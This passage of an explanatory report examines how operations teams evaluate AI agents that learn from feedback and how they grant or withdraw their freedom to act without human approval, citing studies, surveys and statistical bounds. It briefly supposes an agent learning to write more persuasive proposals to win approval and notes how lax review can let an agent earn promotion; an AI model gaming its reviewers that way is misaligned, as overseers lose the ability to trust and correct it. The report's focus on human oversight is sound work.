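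The wider literature has the same gap. Bilal and colleagues count 28 studies that directly evaluate language models on operations work, and none was mainly a long-term study of how people and an agent work together. They classify each study by its main contribution, so some may contain shorter observations of reviewers. But nobody seems to have followed a group of reviewers for a year to see whether their catch rate fell as the agent improved.

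### Customer support at Airbnb and office questions at NVIDIA

Companies have measured feedback loops more thoroughly in other kinds of work. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Airbnb with 40 customer-support staff. Software found relevant documents and suggested two replies to each customer. Staff chose the better reply, said whether they would use it and why, rated the documents, and noted any missing information. Airbnb then retrained the software on this feedback.

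For comparison, Airbnb also retrained the software in the pilot the way it usually had before, on labels that people had produced separately from live support work. The operations studies have no such comparison.

| Measure | Before retraining | Separate labels | Labels from live work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found among the top 75 | 63.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| Share of the top eight documents that were relevant | 35.7% | 39.4% | 41.0% |
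| Helpfulness score (0 to 1) | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Factually correct replies | 85.1% | 86.8% | 88.2% |

Retraining on separate labels accounts for about half to 70% of each gain. A company that retrained on live decisions and compared the result only with the old version would credit those decisions with the whole gain, when much of it comes from retraining on recent examples of any kind. The remaining advantage may also be slightly overstated, because the test used labels from live work and so probably favoured the software trained on them.

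Staff also used the retrained software's suggestions 4.5% more often. But the pilot collected just over 5,000 cases, which 40 people could label in about 12 working days at 11 cases each per day. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot was too short to show how people's labelling would change over time.

In one of their smaller experiments, which is relevant to approval, they trained the software on the replies that staff preferred. Helpfulness rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but the accuracy of the cited sources fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When they kept only the preferred replies that staff had also decided to use, helpfulness reached just 0.718, but source accuracy rose to 0.137. An operations team that trained an agent only on which proposals engineers liked might also get proposals that score as more helpful but have worse sources.

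Staff were better at identifying missing information while they were still working on a case than afterwards. Reviewers agreed with 76.5% of the missing-information labels made during the case and 63.9% of those made later. Staff's other judgements were about as reliable either way. The retailer's engineer could therefore note a missing fact when she rejects a restart and fill in the rest of the form after the incident.

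NVIDIA's study covers a longer period but measures less improvement. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes an internal assistant that answers employees' questions about subjects such as holidays and company policy. Over three months, employees gave its answers 729 thumbs-up and 495 thumbs-down. The researchers traced 5.25% of the negative ratings to questions that the software sent to the wrong specialist component, and estimated that another 3.2% came from badly reworded questions.

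NVIDIA then retrained a smaller model to choose the component. It was right 96% of the time, the same as the larger model it replaced, and took 0.08 seconds instead of 0.26. The change probably also saved money, but it did not make this part of the assistant more accurate.

Accuracy at rewording questions rose from 73.8% to 77.5%. However, both the training and the test questions came from a set of 5,000 that a language model had generated from four real mistakes. The gain shows that the new model handles variations on those four mistakes better, but it is weak evidence that the model handles employees' actual questions better. More than 90% of the negative ratings had causes other than rewording errors, and Shukla and colleagues don't report whether the share of negative ratings fell after the update.

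The study also shows how unreliable automatic labels can be. A language model flagged 140 questions as having gone to the wrong component, but only 32 of them had. The paper reports a 77% error detection rate for this method, but that figure seems to be the share of its flags that were wrong.

An approval gate collects a decision on every proposal it holds, whereas NVIDIA's employees probably rated only about one answer in 20. Operations teams therefore get more complete feedback, but each decision is less reliable than a support worker's judgment of a reply. The support worker can usually judge the reply by reading it, while the retailer's engineer couldn't have known from her screen what the restart would do to the warehouse.

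### Other reasons an agent can seem to improve

Suppose the retailer's engineers approve 90% of the agent's proposals in June and 97% in December, and incidents also get shorter. Several things other than the agent learning from the engineers could have produced these figures, although managers would naturally conclude that it had learned from them.

The company that supplies the language model may have released a new version in September, and the choice of model can matter as much as feedback does. In the Lenovo researchers' laboratory test, the full system got 16.5% of answers right with one model, 11.3% with another and 3.0% with a third. The gap between the best and the worst is larger than the gain from training.

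The incidents may also have become easier. At Lenovo the agent was right 97% of the time on routine incidents and 54% of the time on others. If routine incidents had risen from 70% of the total to 80%, overall accuracy would have gone from 84% to 88% without any learning. Conversely, if engineers permanently fix the simple faults that the agent handles well, the remaining incidents are harder, and overall accuracy can fall even though the agent has improved.

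Better tools and data have a similar effect. If the retailer's data centre started recording traces in October, the agent could follow a slow payment to the database, and its diagnoses would improve at once. Between the two phases at AWS, the agent's tools changed from simple functions into agents with their own instructions, so even a clear improvement in phase 2 would have had at least two possible causes.

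A higher approval rate may reflect a change in the reviewers rather than the agent, since approvals also rise when engineers catch fewer bad proposals. Incidents can also get shorter because engineers improve. A clearer runbook helps the on-call engineer as well as the agent, and an engineer who has read it may fix the next incident faster. A company that only wants shorter incidents may not care whether the engineer or the agent improved, but it should care if it plans to let the agent work alone.

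Finally, companies often introduce new tools after a bad period. Incidents would probably have become shorter anyway, just as AWS's average fell after its very bad third week.

### A trial that could separate the causes

A company with a dozen operations teams could test whether an agent learns from feedback by turning the feedback loop on for half the teams and off for the rest. All the teams would use the same agent, language model version, tools and approval gate. The gate would record every decision, but only decisions and verified outcomes from teams with the loop on would change what the agent does later. If the supplier withdraws the model during the test, the company should switch both groups to the same replacement on the same day.

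The company should assign whole teams, not individual incidents, to work with or without feedback, because engineers remember what they have learned and share a runbook. If feedback were on for only half of one team's incidents, its effects would soon spread to the other half. Teams without feedback should keep maintaining their runbooks by hand. Otherwise the trial would compare a learning agent with one whose instructions were going out of date, which would exaggerate the benefit of feedback.

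Teams differ, so the company could match them in pairs by workload and type of system, then toss a coin to decide which team in each pair gets feedback. Six pairs would be a reasonable minimum. If feedback made no difference, there would be a 1 in 64 chance that the team with feedback improved more in all six pairs. With three pairs, the chance would be 1 in 8, which is too high to rule out luck.

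All the teams should start with a month or two without feedback, to show how they compare beforehand. The effect of the feedback is then

effect = change in teams with feedback − change in teams without it

Suppose 70% of proposals are right in both groups at the start. Six months later, the figure is 80% with feedback and 77% without. Feedback then accounts for three percentage points of the improvement, and the other seven came from something that affected both groups, such as better monitoring or easier incidents. A company without a comparison group would have credited all ten points to learning. A real learning effect should also grow as cases accumulate, so if the groups already differ in the first week of feedback, something else probably caused the difference.

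The main measure should be the share of proposals that were right, as judged by experts who know the verified outcome but not which group the proposal came from. Approval rates are unsuitable because the agent might learn from feedback to write more persuasively. The company should also count how often the agent repeats corrected mistakes, probably the most direct sign of whether it learned. Seeding faults in both groups would show whether reviewers had become less careful. Time to mitigate is worth recording, but Davidovič's simulations show that it shouldn't decide the result.

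A trial like this needs many incidents. Telling 80% from 77% takes about 2,900 scored proposals in each group by the usual statistical standard (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm). It would take more in practice, because proposals from the same team tend to resemble each other. Telling 80% from 70% takes about 290 in each group. At 14 tickets a week, the AWS team would have needed four years to collect 2,900. Lenovo had enough incidents to supply both groups in about a month, though a useful trial would run longer to see whether the effect lasts.

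The retailer has only one database team, so it can't run this trial, but it can keep a frozen copy of the agent from June, with June's memory and instructions. When a new alert arrives, both versions investigate with the same model and tools, and each writes a proposal. Only the current version's proposal goes to the gate. After the incident, experts score both proposals without knowing which is which. Both versions face the same incidents, so an easier month or a more lenient reviewer can't favour either one. The extra cost would probably be small, since D'Antonio and Xie report an average of about one cent per incident for their agent.

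Nobody would see the effects of the frozen copy's proposals, so the experts would have to estimate them. The retailer should also give both versions the same current inventory. If only the new version's inventory listed the warehouse's link to the database, that version would make better restart proposals even if it had learned nothing from the engineers' rejections.

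## Deciding when to extend or withdraw an agent's freedom to act

An agent can improve for months and still be too unreliable to work alone. At Google's L2, a person approves each change, and at L3 the agent acts without approval. Before moving an action from L2 to L3, the retailer needs to know how often the agent would do harm if nobody checked its proposals.

Closing idle connections on the order database is a good candidate for L3. The agent proposes it about six times a week, and most programs reconnect when they next need the database. It still carries some risk, because the warehouse's dispatch system uses the same database and didn't reconnect after the restart.

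### Moving one action out of approval

The retailer should first write down what the agent may do alone. For example, it may close up to 50 connections that have been idle for ten minutes, at most twice an hour, but never those of the dispatch system. The gate enforces these limits. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends widening an agent's authority one step at a time within one class of action, and not counting evidence from one class towards another. Even a perfect record of closing idle connections would not be evidence for letting the agent perform restarts alone.

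The retailer should also decide in advance what harm rate it will accept, how many cases it needs and who makes the decision. Otherwise a manager who wants the agent to work alone can stop counting cases after a good month.

Next, the retailer collects verified outcomes while engineers still approve every closure. A case is clean if the number of connections fell, payments recovered, and every program that lost a connection was working an hour later. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes measuring how many of an agent's outputs for a single skill needed correction, using separate blocks of consecutive outputs so that one good run isn't counted twice. It also requires a person to explicitly authorise the promotion.

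The agent then needs to be tested on held-out incidents, including some where closing connections is the wrong response. One of these incidents could reproduce the day when a bad network link used up the connections. The survey *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) ranks the possible tests, starting with recorded data, followed by replay, isolated test systems, "shadow mode" and finally small, reversible changes in production. In shadow mode, the agent handles live incidents but can't change anything. If the engineer decides without seeing the agent's answer, the retailer can compare two independent judgements.

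The trial in production should be small, perhaps one closure a day without approval, with a notice to the engineer on call. Weekday mornings are better for it than nights, because the database engineer is at her desk and the warehouse can report a problem at once. A night trial looks safer, but it wouldn't test the main risk, because the warehouse doesn't need the database then.

Monitoring has to change after the promotion because the retailer's engineers no longer approve or reject most closures. The retailer can still send a random one in ten closures to an engineer for a decision, and have an expert examine some of the others afterwards. Jarmak likewise advises checking a sample of the cases that automatic monitors didn't flag, since the flagged ones can't show what the monitors miss.

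Finally, the retailer needs conditions for taking the freedom away. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems, makes promotion slow and demotion fast. It recommends at least three, five and eight review cycles for its three successive promotions, with no critical errors in the evaluation period. Any team member can demote the agent without formal approval. The retailer's conditions might be these:

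| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A closure interrupts payments or dispatch | Return to approval at once, and find the cause |
| Two of the last 20 closures fail verification | Return to approval until an engineer has reviewed both |
| The model, tools or runbook change | Return to approval until the new version passes a replay and a short trial |
| A new program starts using the database | Return to approval until someone has updated the limits |
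| Nobody has time to examine the sample | Stop independent closures |

The second condition uses a rate because a single failed check may be noise. If 1% of closures fail, a block of 20 will contain two or more failures less than 2% of the time. The last condition follows *HAIF*, which also demotes an agent when a team lacks the capacity to check its work. This condition is easy to forget because short-staffed teams are the most tempted to leave the agent alone.

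### Google's Progressive Authorization

Google calls its version of this process Progressive Authorization. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe different requirements for each step. To reach L1, an agent mostly needs tools for monitoring and investigation that engineers will use. For L2, Google must also have confidence in the agent's proposals and a safe way to carry them out. New agents that can change production start at L2.

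The critical step is the move to L3, which an agent makes only for specific, well-bounded scenarios and only after "sustained, statistically significant success rates" on Gold data, the incidents whose fixes experts have verified. Google wants L3 agents to handle routine, predictable problems, such as a local shortage of capacity or a task that fails briefly for a known reason. At L4, an agent must also manage a multi-step response from start to finish. Nightly tests help Google decide whether to release each new version.

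"Statistically significant" is a weaker requirement than it sounds, because its strictness depends on the success rate that Google compares the agent with. An agent that is right in 950 of 1,000 incidents is significantly better than 90%, but it is still wrong once in every 20. The paper doesn't give the rate that Google requires, the number of incidents, or how many kinds of action have reached L3.

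Gold data also record what engineers did but not whether it was harmless. A good result therefore supports starting a limited trial, but only weakly justifies skipping one. Google may well run such trials without describing them.

The paper covers withdrawal in less detail. Google can send a single risky action back to a person and can revoke L3 everywhere in an emergency, but the paper gives no rule for removing L3 from one kind of action whose record slowly gets worse. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes such a rule in a system at "a major cloud provider". Malik works on Microsoft's Azure network. If failures in one category of incident exceed a threshold within a set period, the agent automatically drops a level for that category. If failures rise across all categories, the whole system can go back to giving advice.

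To be promoted in Malik's system, an agent must keep five measures within their limits for a minimum period: its success rate, time to resolution, share of unnecessary or incorrect actions, rollback rate, and human override rate. The override rate is the least reliable of these because tired reviewers may override fewer actions, which could help an agent earn promotion.

Malik reports that the system resolves more than 90% of well-understood failures on its own, takes unneeded action in under 5% of cases, and has never caused a customer-visible impact. The paper gives no incident count for any of these claims. Without one, the last claim is almost impossible to interpret, because no harm in 50 actions is much weaker evidence of safety than no harm in 50,000.

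### What a clean record proves

Suppose the retailer's agent has closed idle connections 300 times without harm. Its true harm rate could be zero, but an agent that does harm 1% of the time would also have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of doing no harm in 300 cases. The chance is smaller for any higher harm rate, so 1% is conventionally called the 95% upper bound on the harm rate.

For n clean cases, the bound is the rate p that solves

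(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and apply it when nobody in a drug trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30. 300 clean cases support a harm rate below 1%, and 3,000 support a rate below 0.1%. A single harmful case raises the 3 to about 4.7, so one harmful case in 300 supports only a rate below 1.6%.

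The number of cases a company needs depends on how much harm a bad change would do. Under the earlier cost rule, a review that costs $55 isn't worthwhile if the average loss it prevents is smaller than that. Making the cautious assumption that reviewers would have caught every bad proposal, the company needs

n = 3 × L ÷ cost of a review

where L is the loss from a bad change. If a bad closure costs the retailer $5,000, it needs about 270 clean cases, or 45 weeks at six a week. If a bad restart costs $200,000, it needs about 11,000, which would take roughly 900 years at one restart a month. No record will ever justify unsupervised restarts of that database, however good the agent becomes. The retailer would have to make restarts less harmful first.

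An approval doesn't count as a clean case, partly because reviewers miss bad proposals. Even a verified outcome can mislead while a reviewer is involved, because it depends on both the agent and the reviewer. Suppose the agent makes 306 proposals, engineers rightly stop six, and the other 300 do no harm. The combined record is perfect, but the agent alone was wrong in six of 306 cases, or about 2%, with an upper bound of nearly 4%. Without review, those six changes would have run. The retailer should therefore count every correct rejection, and every edit that removed a fault, as a failure by the agent.

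The bound also assumes that somebody would have noticed any harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who find no side effects to check how thoroughly and for how long the trial monitored for them. If the retailer's checks detect only half of harmful closures, the bound doubles, and 300 cases with no detected harm support only the claim that fewer than 2% of closures are harmful.

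The rule also assumes that the cases are independent. If one faulty program keeps leaving connections open and the agent closes them every day, the retailer has mostly seen the same case many times. Counting each incident once is safer, so 300 closures from 60 incidents support only an upper bound of 5%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, notes that the rule also works for subgroups, such as one age group. If only 40 of the 300 closures happened during the warehouse's busiest hours, the bound for those hours is 7.5%.

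A company can also overestimate an agent's safety if it restarts the count of clean cases after every failure. An agent that does harm in 1% of cases will eventually produce 300 clean cases in a row, after about 1,900 cases on average. The company should restart the count only when engineers have found and fixed the cause of the failure, and it should keep the earlier cases on record.

This test will almost always miss rare disasters. If an action wipes out customer data once in 100,000 times, 3,000 trials have only a 3% chance of revealing it, and ruling out a rate that high would take 300,000 trials without data loss. The disaster may also depend on something that never happened during the trial, such as a switch to the backup data centre. The company therefore has to limit the worst possible loss through permissions, backups and caps on how much the agent can change at once. Under Jarmak's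 scheme, some actions always need approval, whatever the agent's record.

### When the agent or the system changes

An agent's clean record is evidence only about the version that earned it. If the retailer's supplier replaces the language model, the 300 cases were handled by what is now a different agent. *Soei* (2026), which proposes autonomy levels for coding agents, handles this by replaying old tasks and automatically demoting an agent if, for example, a model upgrade increases its errors. Checking the model's name isn't enough, because an agent's tools can change while its model stays the same, as *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* points out.

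The retailer doesn't have to discard the whole record, though. It can give the new version the saved evidence from all 300 cases. Where the new version proposes the same closure, the old outcome still applies. If the proposals match in 290 cases, experts need to judge only the other ten. A short trial should then cover what this replay missed.

A changed system is harder to deal with. If the retailer connects a new loyalty scheme to the order database, even an unchanged agent may close connections that the scheme needs, and replaying last year's cases would not reveal the problem.

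Learning from feedback therefore conflicts with earning autonomy. Each runbook edit or new memory creates a slightly different version of the agent, and an agent that changed every day would never complete 300 cases in one version. The problem is worst at the highest of Malik's levels, where the agent refines its own procedures. The retailer could release edits together once a month, with a replay each time. It could make an exception for edits that only make the agent ask for approval more often, since these barely weaken the record.

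### How much freedom agents have now

In the May 2026 networking survey, 28.5% of 330 IT professionals allowed autonomous actions and 60% kept a manual trigger. Bob Laliberte of theCUBE Research, the analyst firm behind the survey, told TechTarget that about 20% usually reported autonomous actions in his earlier surveys.

With 330 answers, sampling error is about five percentage points, so the rise is probably real if the surveys asked similar people the same question. The figures don't measure how much these companies' agents do alone, and a company that lets software restart one type of switch may count the same as one that automates most of its network. When Laliberte asked about the biggest barrier to autonomous action, 59.7% chose trust or the time needed to validate the technology. The survey combines these in one answer, but they need different remedies. A company that hasn't had time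 to validate the technology needs more cases, while one that lacks trust despite a long clean record may need better checks on outcomes.

Other surveys suggest a much faster change. According to *The end of the human in the loop*, a report on a survey by the network supplier Extreme Networks, 57% of 200 senior technology executives expect to remove people from decision-making within a year. This is a forecast, though, and Extreme Networks sells AI products. At the time of the survey, 60% of the executives' organisations still kept a person in the loop.

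Published tests lag behind both surveys. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* examined 22 systems that use language models. Twenty only advised or investigated, and two acted alone within set limits. None had been evaluated while making changes under human supervision, the stage where a company would normally build up an agent's record. Researchers had tested one of the two that acted alone with 20 engineers on five incidents, and the other on benchmarks. According to the survey, there is less evidence for systems with more authority because testing a real action exposes real systems to its mistakes.

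### Trust, habit or better supervision

The most detailed data on how people extend an agent's freedom come from programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined use of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those who had reached 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

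Anthropic interprets this mainly as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Some of its evidence also suggests that the agent had earned more trust. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But these users work for the company that makes the product, and Claude judged which tasks had succeeded.

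The increase in interruptions is weaker evidence of careful supervision than it seems. People who approve every step can stop the agent by refusing one, so they rarely need to interrupt. Once they turn approval off, they can stop it only by interrupting, so they'll probably interrupt more even if they pay less attention overall. People also interrupt for reasons unrelated to safety. In 32% of cases they wanted to supply missing technical context or correct something, in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% they already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

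Habit could explain much of the rise in automatic approval. Because manual approval was the default, some people may have needed time to grow tired of the questions and find the setting for automatic approval. The most experienced people were also unusually heavy users, who may have preferred less supervision from the beginning. The study covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day.

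The study can't show which explanation matters most, because it doesn't report whether experienced users let fewer harmful actions through. A test with seeded faults could show this by comparing how often the same people stopped harmful actions in their first and sixth months. Until someone runs such a test, a rising share of automatic approvals shows only that people have become comfortable with an agent.

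Anthropic concludes that rules requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the conclusion is consistent with the low catch rates in its later experiment. It applies less well to operations. Anthropic itself notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release, and they can't do that with the restart of a live database.

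### Whether engineers should keep their manual skills

People disagree about where this process should end. *Decision models and the possibility of NoOps* describes four stages of work at Thoughtworks, a consultancy that builds agents for IT operations. In late 2024, people answered every support ticket with the help of AI suggestions. By the third quarter of 2025, agents responded first to low-risk requests, and people stepped in when an agent's confidence was low. From early 2026, agents planned and carried out fixes and closed the tickets. In September 2026, Thoughtworks decided to move the sorting of requests to "decision models", small, fast models that classify requests instead of writing text. The system then either repairs the fault or escalates it. People observe and help but no longer intervene in individual tasks, which Thoughtworks calls "no-human operations".

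The name overstates the change, since some requests still go to people. Thoughtworks lists deciding when to involve them as the main risk of the last stage, but its article gives no failure rates. The decision models' low cost seems to have driven the latest move at least as much as any proof of reliability. Thoughtworks' *AIOps*, a review of its work in 2025, said that automatic repair had "not scaled beyond controlled environments". Models have improved since then, but results are needed to show that the obstacles have gone.

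Google takes a similar position on skills. Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that as AI takes over routine fixes, trying to preserve "unscalable manual intervention skills" is counterproductive, and that engineers should instead design the limits, select the test data and govern the agents.

The classic objection comes from *Ironies of Automation* (1983), in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave operators with the rest. Operators must take over when something unusual goes wrong, although they have had little recent practice and may not know what the system was just doing. Bainbridge also warned that the first operators of an automated plant rely on skills they gained by running it manually, which their successors will have had no chance to learn. She concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest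 investment in operator training.

Google's design fits this description closely. When AI Operator can't find a cause, or a problem falls outside its limits, it hands the incident to an engineer. If engineers revoke L3 in a catastrophic outage, they have to do the agents' work themselves. Google's best reply is that the agent also hands over its full investigation, so the engineer doesn't start from nothing. Another fair reply is that routine work is poor practice for a disaster, since an engineer can drain a cell many times without learning how to diagnose a regional failure.

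But people still need the old knowledge to do the new job. Someone had to learn about the warehouse's link to the order database before anyone could write a limit to protect it. Google also needs engineers' fixes for its Gold data, so if agents handle all the routine incidents, engineers will produce fewer examples for testing the agents.

Evidence from other professions suggests that people do lose skills they rarely practise, but some more than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a flight simulator. Despite little practice, the pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments.

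Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload might explain part of the fall. Nobody seems to have made a comparable measurement for engineers who supervise agents, and Jarmak calls applying Bainbridge's argument to them "analogical rather than measured".

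The pilots' results suggest a compromise. Google is probably right that engineers needn't practise typing the commands for a routine fix, but they are likely to lose their skill at diagnosis if the agent always investigates first. The retailer already sends some closures to an engineer at random, and these could also serve as practice if she makes her own diagnosis before she sees the agent's.

The retailer could also turn the agent off for one afternoon each quarter and give its engineers recorded incidents to diagnose. If the engineers take longer each time, the company is losing its ability to withdraw the agent's freedom, regardless of its written conditions for doing so. It should then return some of the manual work to them before it promotes another action.
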